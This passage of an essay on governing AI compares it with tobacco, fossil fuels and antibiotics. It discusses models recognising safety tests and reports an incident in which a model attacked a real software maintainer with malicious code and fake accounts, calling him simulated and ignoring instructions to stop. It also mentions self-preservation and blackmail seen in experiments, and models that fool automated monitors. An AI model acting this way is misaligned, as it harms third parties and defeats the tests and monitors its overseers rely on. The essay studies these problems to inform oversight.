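Tobacco companies, by contrast, prepared for regulation long before it arrived, by lobbying and by redesigning cigarettes around the official measurement. In the 1970s they sold "low-tar" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter. The holes let in air that diluted the smoke when the cigarettes were tested on the smoking machines that produced the official tar figures. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers and drew harder, so they took in far more tar than the figures suggested. But the companies did all the planning, and the cigarettes had no way to detect a test and respond to it. Once a regulator had a packet in the laboratory, the company could do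 nothing more to influence the result, so a better machine would have produced more accurate figures.

An AI company can plan in the same way, but its product may plan too. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An AI agent would need this kind of knowledge to act strategically towards its overseer, but using it to get round the overseer would be a further step.

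### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished two devils that a person trying to bring order to the world might face. The first is nature's disorder, which may take all our resources to understand but doesn't change to confuse us again once we understand it. Wiener called this devil Augustinian, after the theologian who saw evil as an absence of good. The second is an opponent who bluffs, hides its policy, and changes that policy when we begin to discover it. He called this one Manichaean, after a religion in which evil was a rival power.

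Wiener observed that a physicist can take as long as an experiment needs and is judged by the best moments of a career. A chess player has to worry about the worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Climate scientists are like the physicist, since one good method can make up for a dozen failed ones and nothing in the climate exploits the failures. People testing a system with strategic agency would have to worry about their worst moments, as the chess player does.

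Wiener admitted that living things are hard to class as either passive hazards or opponents, since a germ that medicine seems to have beaten may mutate as if on purpose. He also compared a machine that learns to a genie let out of its bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as people would have. Yet he thought it a serious mistake to see opponents everywhere, because a scientist with a detective's suspicions wastes time "shadow-boxing with ghosts". Testers need evidence before they treat an AI system as passive or as an opponent. If they wrongly assume it is passive, they may miss a danger, and if they wrongly assume it is an opponent, they may spend years guarding against tricks it would never play.

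### How a clean test result can mislead

The argument that AI testing has this problem runs as follows:

1. A safety test supports a claim about ordinary use only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use.
2. Some AI systems can tell tests from use, at least some of the time.
3. A system that can tell them apart may behave differently in each.
4. So a clean result may reflect recognition of the test and not the safety of the system.

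A machine can change its behavior when tested even if it has no mind. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had come across the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software because they had written it, but training could produce similar behavior in an AI model without any engineer intending it or knowing about it.

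The second premise has good support. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same view and asks researchers for tests that models can't distinguish from real use.

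The third premise needs separate evidence, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's findings from tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 per cent. So recognition does affect choices, but cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

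### What a thousand clean tests are worth

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

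A thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in a thousand tests would be less than 5 per cent.

Suppose the system recognises 800 of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use. Only the other 200 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to about 1.5 per cent. Over a million real tasks, the clean record would be compatible with up to 15,000 failures instead of 3,000. If the system recognises all the tests, *n* is zero, and the result is equally compatible with every failure rate.

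| Tests recognised, out of 1,000 | Informative tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed for a 0.3% bound at that rate of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| 990 | 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no bound | no number is enough |

The bound increases most near the bottom of the table, where recognition rates are highest. If a system recognises half its tests, the bound only doubles, and testers can offset this by running twice as many. An increase in recognition from 80 to 99 per cent multiplies the number of tests needed by twenty.

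The calculation treats a recognised test as no evidence, which is the worst case. If the system would have behaved just as well without recognising any tests, all thousand count and the bound is still 0.3 per cent. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies, or how many tests the system recognised. The unrecognised tests also have to resemble real use, which they may not if short, easy tasks arouse the least suspicion.

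A harder problem is that the formula assumes the same failure rate in every run. A system that fails at random in one task in a thousand is a nuisance, but its record could be identical to that of a system that fails just as often by waiting for the task where failure would matter most. The formula bounds the average failure rate, which matters less than the worst failure when the system is acting as an opponent.

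*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring to the extent that the models either failed to recognise the tests or would have behaved the same way outside them.

### The British institute's July incident

The fullest evidence about how a model's beliefs about tests affect its behaviour comes from an accident. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left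 internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

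During the attack the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether that belief explained the attack. They recreated the situation without internet access and edited the summary that the model used to remember its earlier work. The edits added as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

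After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tried showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions. Interviewing such a model would have given a misleading picture of what it would do.

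Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed fifteen types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had only indirect evidence for that. The fake accounts meet the definition of strategic agency on a small scale, even though a drive to finish a task isn't a plan against the institute. The model anticipated that a person whose review was a safeguard might refuse, and it acted to overcome the refusal.

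The researchers then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also lists the main reason given in each model's written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
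| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same clean score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of perceived practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. Its two successors in the table tried in 7 and 32 per cent of runs. A clean result can therefore mislead even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

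Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they were also far more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct rather than their skill. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from the models' better recognition of such tests.

Even measuring how often a model recognises a test proved difficult. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a conduct test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a conduct test 45 per cent of the time. For a model with a thousand clean tests, the first figure would give a bound of 0.3 per cent and the second 0.5 per cent, so the uncertainty matters little here. It would matter a great deal for a model that mentioned tests in half its runs but could identify nearly all of them.

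A model that suspects a conduct test is likely to behave better than usual, but one that thinks its targets are imaginary may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the open internet. In the July incident, however, Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person, which suggests that testers shouldn't simply discount such failures. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

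### Governments that no longer need their citizens

AI could also weaken the institutions that govern it even if no system recognises that it is being tested or plans anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states mostly serve people, though imperfectly. People keep it that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but these institutions also depend on human work. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for around 70 per cent of spending. Shops sell coffee because people who want it can pay for it with money they earn by doing useful work.

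If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, because it no longer relies on taxing their income. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters could use the state to protect wages, for instance, but companies made richer by automation could use their money to influence the state and public opinion. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that getting individual systems to follow their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

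The decline might be hard to see. People could become richer in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while their part in economic decisions shrank towards nothing. At worst they might be unable to afford land or energy, because AI businesses would outbid them. The paper proposes some ways to slow the process but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Warming doesn't weaken parliaments in this way. Floods and failed harvests can bankrupt a government or bring it down, but the next one will still need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Smoking and antibiotic resistance don't make a state less dependent on its population either. If anything, a state that needs healthy workers has a reason to fight disease. Governments were slow to act on all three harms, but they still needed the people being harmed, which gave them some reason to respond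 eventually.

Oil revenue is a closer parallel than warming. Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil money find it easier to ignore citizens whose taxes they hardly need. This may not be inevitable, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one. If the same holds for AI, much depends on how strong institutions are before the new revenue arrives.

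A fairly good objection to the disempowerment argument is that everyone could live as pensioners do. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments look after them rather well because they vote. The most likely reply, which is plausible but untested, is that pensioners depend on a state that still needs their children, so no government has ever had to decide whether to keep honouring the votes of a population it could do without. The disempowerment argument also requires AI to replace most human labour, including the new kinds of work that earlier automation always created. Labour's share of income has long been stable, which is evidence so far that this replacement has not begun on a large scale.

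Voters would also keep most of their power in the early stages. In a gradual takeoff, they would have some years to protect it, perhaps by writing shares in AI profits or limits on automated government into law. But legislators would be learning about the problem while becoming less dependent on voters. Delay would therefore both allow damage in the meantime and weaken the eventual response.

### Habits, selection and planning

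Someone could accept all the test results and still deny that present systems plan anything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds some converging support for the plausibility of certain properties that could lead to loss of control, and mixed evidence for others. It also notes that a model may recognise a test simply because the questions were in its training data. Habit could explain the July incident quite well. If training rewards a model for finishing hard tasks, the model may learn to produce whatever reasoning keeps it working, without any representation of an overseer.

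This account is reasonable for much of the evidence, but it may not explain all of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have seen in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances. A model that tries to prevent its replacement is responding to something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether it does so by planning or by imitating stories about threatened machines.

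If a model behaves well whenever it encounters the familiar signs of a test, those tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, whether the good behaviour comes from habit or calculation. The cause matters more when somebody tries to fix the problem. A habit tied to particular signs should disappear when the testers remove them, but a system that reasons about why someone would set such a task could recognise a test unlike any it has met before.

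Antibiotic resistance is another reason to doubt that strategic agency is the right dividing line. Bacteria have become resistant to drug after drug without planning to, and Wiener noted that selection can make something nobody designed appear purposeful. Training is also a kind of selection. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, the model may behave well, or it may still behave badly in ways the detector misses. Antibiotic resistance is therefore the most useful guide here of the three slow harms, and writers who say that AI is unique because it "fights back" overlook it.

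The remaining difference is that AI systems may respond to a test without earlier exposure to it. Doctors can hold back a new antibiotic, and it will usually work when they first use it because few bacteria have met anything like it. If AI systems adapted only by selection, a test kept secret until needed would have the same advantage. But several of the more recent models often suspected the purpose of the 100 exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues built, even though the exercises were new. The models may have been reacting to general signs that many tests share, so this doesn't prove that they reasoned about the testers. It does suggest that a test kept secret is less likely to stay effective than an antibiotic held in reserve.

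### A hazard that people can question

AI is easier to govern than bacteria or tobacco companies in one respect, because its developers can inspect it, change it and ask it for help. A developer can retrain a model, which a doctor cannot do with the bacteria in a patient, and can then replace every copy it runs itself, but not copies that others have downloaded. The researchers in the British study say they could not have understood the incident without access to the models' written reasoning. Tobacco companies, by contrast, spent decades hiding their internal reasoning from regulators.

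AI can also search for misconduct on a scale that people couldn't manage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, hastier search with AI agents had missed the transcripts containing one of the four.

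This help is worth having, but it depends on the same systems that people are trying to check. Anthropic concluded from one of its own incidents that an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A second model trained in a similar way might be misled by the same reasoning, so outside inspectors would learn more if they used different models and looked at actions as well as explanations. Retraining has a similar weakness. After a developer trains away a test failure, rerunning the same test won't show whether the model has become safer or has learned to recognise that kind of test.

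## Who gains, and what restraint costs

Outside inspectors can enter an AI laboratory only if the company invites them or a law requires it to admit them. The company has a lot of money at stake in such a law, while most of the people it would protect will never hear of it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the smaller side so often wins such contests.

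### Why small groups out-organise large ones

Suppose a rule would be worth *V* in total to *n* people, who would share the benefit equally, and that campaigning for it would cost one of them *c*. Someone whose campaign was sure to succeed would gain *V*/*n*, so campaigning alone pays only if

*V*/*n* > *c*

A rule worth $1 billion to five companies is worth $200 million to each, and any of them would hire lobbyists to get it. Shared among 300 million people, the same $1 billion comes to $3.33 each, less than it would cost to travel to a demonstration. Even if all 300 million wanted the rule, they might not campaign for it, because each would benefit whether or not they had helped.

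Olson (2008) adds in *collective action*, an economics dictionary article, that small groups can make sure everyone contributes by using selective incentives, which reward or penalise individual members. The usual result is an "exploitation of the great by the small", in which a few organised people gain at the expense of the many.

A further difficulty is that future victims don't know they will be victims. The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about people who will one day be shot. It applies equally to a 20-year-old smoker who will get cancer at 60 and to the patients of a hospital that someone may attack with AI.

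### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought Olson's pattern was only one of several. A theory with a single explanation of regulation, Wilson wrote, is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out the alternative, which depends on how narrowly a policy's costs and benefits fall:

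| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the few usually get their way, often unnoticed |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy usually fails unless someone organises the many | Majoritarian politics: neither side has organised, so general opinion matters more |

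The table sorts policy changes, as Gustavsson (1980) noted in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, so a product such as antibiotics can appear in more than one box. Britain's Penicillin Act was majoritarian because it slightly burdened many patients and gave many patients a little protection. The later permission to put penicillin in animal feed was client politics, because it enriched farmers and drug companies at a small risk to everyone else.

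Most rules on cigarettes fit the category of entrepreneurial politics, since a few manufacturers lose heavily and the public gains. Most rules on fossil fuels fit it too, although a carbon tax also costs every motorist a noticeable amount.

A safety rule for frontier developers also looks entrepreneurial, but only in part. A few companies and their investors would pay for it, and everybody else would be safer. But AI's more than a billion users would lose something if better models came later or cost more, so the burden is both concentrated and widely spread. Some of the benefits are concentrated as well. A company that already does the required tests gains when its rivals have to do them, and people who live next to a planned data centre gain if nobody builds it.

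A worse problem, which the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised in 1981 and DeLong calls crucial, is that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. A tobacco farmer in 1964 could tell which side to be on, but a programmer today can't know whether AI will double programmers' pay or abolish the job. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself decides who bears the costs, and so looks at which side has organised instead. For AI, that is easier to determine, and it changed during 2026.

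### The 2026 midterm elections

Entrepreneurial politics needs someone to organise the beneficiaries, and several American politicians took on that role. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill, announced runs for Congress in 2025 (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*). Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a federal bill on frontier AI, argued after the elections that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

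The industry had organised first. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by OpenAI's president and by venture capitalists, launched in August 2025. A rival network, Public First, followed months later, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). The industry had also won a federal order against state AI laws, which *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. Olson's account fits these events well up to this point.

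The analogy stopped fitting in the autumn. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The industry then lost the contested races it did enter. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one competitive race for Leading the Future, the South Carolina Senate seat, while Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts three. Public First, a rival network with an interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

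The winning side was also organised. By Gage's figures, groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million, while the industry side spent $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First, though Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its donations on elections. Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave to the campaign groups directly, and other money came from AI workers and teachers' unions. In Wilson's terms, AI had moved from entrepreneurial to interest-group politics, partly because a frontier developer paid to publicise the danger of its own product, which has little precedent in tobacco or oil.

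The money's effect is also doubtful. Four of the Democrats Public First backed won, while four of the five Republicans Gage lists lost. The same network backed both groups for the same cause, so the difference was presumably due to the Democratic landslide, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers, but $170 million of the $250 million she counted came from crypto.

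Observers also disagree about how much AI influenced voters. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but many of them may have intended to vote the same way anyway.

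The local votes on data centres are better evidence, because people were voting directly on AI infrastructure. The industry lost 40 of 41. But the people who would suffer knew it, since they lived nearby and could see their electricity bills. Their success doesn't show that voters will organise as well around what happens inside a laboratory. The votes may still slow the laboratories down. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity.

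Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill in early 2027, although President Trump would have to sign it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats won without agreeing on AI policy. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, organised opponents usually respond to a public outcry by calling for more study and waiting for attention to fade. Delay helps an AI company more than it helped a cigarette company, because the AI product changes in the meantime and the study goes out of date.

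### What people would give up

Limits meet resistance partly because of lobbying and partly because people would lose something under them. How much they would lose differs greatly among the four cases.

Restraint is easy to justify for cigarettes. They kill nearly two-thirds of long-term users, according to ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026). Smokers enjoy them, but part of that pleasure is relief from the craving that earlier cigarettes caused, and people who want nicotine can get it from gum or a patch.

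Fossil fuels gave people heat, light and transport, and giving those up would be a disaster. Climate restraint has increasingly meant buying a different product instead, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel is as useful as one from fossil fuels. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined.

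Antibiotics save lives, and serious bacterial infections often have no other treatment. But doctors who hold back an antibiotic are saving it for a patient who will need it more, so the benefit given up now is recovered later from the same drug. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, says that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and that the benefits of AI make restraint far harder to argue for than it ever was in climate politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei sells AI, so the forecast deserves some discount, but even a heavily discounted version would be a large benefit.

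Most proposals for restraint would postpone that benefit without abandoning it. Suppose a delay of *t* years costs *B* lives a year in cures that arrive late, and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills *L* people by Δ*p*. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × *t*

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have saved a tenth of them, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough. The calculation leaves out economic growth, which counts against delay, and future generations, which count in favour of it. It also doesn't show whether a delay would reduce the risk. Present models would remain available during a delay, and specialised ones might provide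 some of the medical benefits without the general abilities that cause most concern. Only the benefits that require the most capable general systems have no evident substitute.

Military strength doesn't fit the calculation, because its value depends on what rivals have. A country that forgoes a better weapon loses nothing if its rival does the same, but otherwise it may lose a war.

### Free-riding and racing

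Take two countries, A and B. Cutting a tonne of carbon costs the country that does it 3 and benefits each country by 2. With AI, suppose that training a more powerful model while the rival holds back gives a lead worth *a* = 3, which the rival loses, and that each model trained imposes a risk of *r* = 2 on both countries. If both train, neither gets a lead. These invented numbers give the following results, with A's result first and B's second:

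| | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only A holds back | −1, 2 | −5, 1 |
| Neither holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −4 |

Climate change and AI are equally good examples of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had agreed to hold back. But a country that cuts carbon alone bears only a modest cost, while its neighbour benefits from slightly cooler weather without paying for it. A country that restrains its AI development alone strengthens a rival that may use that strength against it.

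So cheating matters more with AI than with carbon. A country that discovers its neighbour has secretly burned coal for three years can start burning coal again and is not much worse off, but one that discovers a secret three-year AI training programme may be unable to catch up. Carbon agreements can survive the slow and patchy inspection they have often had. Inspectors would need to detect violations of an AI agreement while there was still time to respond.

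Companies face the same temptation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier together, which is roughly the request one would expect from the table.

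### The total, the weakest and the best

Free-riding is harder to overcome for some shared goods than for others. The economist Scott Barrett distinguished three kinds in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some goods depend on everyone's total effort, as slowing climate change does. Others depend on the weakest participant, as eradicating smallpox did, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. The third kind depends on the single best effort, since one country that deflected an asteroid would save everybody.

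If three developers put 9, 9 and 2 units of effort into safety, the total is 20, the best is 9 and the weakest is 2. Whether the world is safe depends on which of these three numbers determines the outcome.

Antimicrobial resistance involves three collective action problems. Weldon, Liddell and Outterson, in *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance?*, describe overuse as a commons problem, because the harm depends on total use. Poor access to drugs in some countries is a weakest-link problem, because disease spreads from there to everywhere else. Developing new drugs is a "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone hopes somebody else will pay for the research.

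AI safety divides in a similar way. Finding a method that makes models reliably follow instructions is a best-effort problem, because one company can publish the method for all. A handful of companies may find the research worth paying for even if the rest contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this possibility in general terms and notes that the contributors can't punish the others by withdrawing without hurting themselves. A company that withheld a safety method from a careless rival, for example, would be exposed to the risks of the rival's unsafe model.

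Using the method is a weakest-link problem. If one developer skips it and loses control of a powerful system, the others' precautions won't help much, and a thief will steal a model from whichever company guards it worst. Only developers capable of building dangerous systems matter here, and there are few at present. In a gradual takeoff, the methods for building such systems would have years to spread, so the number of capable developers would probably grow. Defending hospitals and power grids is closer to a total-effort problem, since each one can protect its own patients or customers by improving its security, even if others do nothing.

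In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's best effort is meant to raise the minimum standard at the others. Recruitment is one way to do this. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt or help with hiring. It is less plausible for a practice that would make a company lose its place in the race, and Amodei acknowledges that staying in front to set an example also accelerates the field.

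### What Anthropic's six weeks bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth of a 12-month lead and a quarter of a 6-month one.

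The forecasters at the AI Futures Project got a much smaller figure. In their model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using the same project's takeoff model, so its results are not an independent check.

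| Restraint | Lifland: AI research fully automated | Lifland: nearly all white-collar work automated | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after each model | about 2 months later* | 3½ to 5 months later* | 126 days later |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

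If the forecasters are right about the six weeks, the pause delayed the company's capabilities by only two or three days. That made it ineffective, but it also means the company gave up only about that much of its lead. Amodei can't easily claim both that the sacrifice was large and that the forecasters' model is correct. Investors don't seem to have seen a large sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) relays in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, although share prices move for many reasons. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was only a natural gap between training runs.

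But days of delay are a poor measure of better security. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, it strengthened a weak link, and the figure of two to three days doesn't include that benefit. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic did this.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are behaving much as one would expect from the AI column of the table, with some exceptions. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. AsiaOne reported in October 2026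 that China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies.

After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026). In November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The American Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

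Rivals can cooperate on an incident channel, but not on a promise to slow down, because each side gains from using the channel even if the other is racing. Neither country has made such a promise.

Amodei wants both export controls and talks with China, and the two can be compatible, because a longer lead gives American companies time to work on safety without falling behind. The controls don't require companies to use the time that way, though, and China may see any later proposal for a joint slowdown as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. *Notes from the other existential risk* questions the race argument itself, which may be convenient for American companies that want to avoid strict rules at home. The essay notes that climate campaigners long regarded China as a wrecker of climate efforts before its factories made clean energy cheap.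 China built those factories for its own commercial reasons. An AI agreement would also have to rest on self-interest, and the most obvious such motive is fear of an accident.

### Few companies to supervise

Restraint would be easier to monitor in AI, however, because regulators could put inspectors inside every frontier developer, whereas they can't visit a billion smokers or motorists. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, citing bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. A few companies also supply most of the advanced chips, so a government can control who trains large models by controlling chip sales, and the November rule attempts something like that.

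Olson's argument also gives some reason for hope. If small groups organise easily, five companies should find it easier to agree on restraint than two hundred countries do. They would need permission, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination will require government support.

Having few AI developers makes supervision easy for a government that has decided to supervise, but it also helps the companies prevent that decision. A few companies dominated the American cigarette market too, and for decades that mainly helped them coordinate their denials. It helped governments only in the 1990s, when the states had a short list of companies to sue. With AI, the advantage to governments may not last. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argue that controlling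 which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### A race nobody can safely win

The case for racing holds only if winning is worth having. In the two-country example, a country gains by training only because the lead, *a* = 3, exceeds the risk, *r* = 2. If *r* is 4 instead, training leaves a country worse off whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the country gets −1 by training and 0 by holding back. If the rival trains, it gets −8 by training and −7 by holding back. Each country therefore holds back out of self-interest, without having to trust the other or sign anything.

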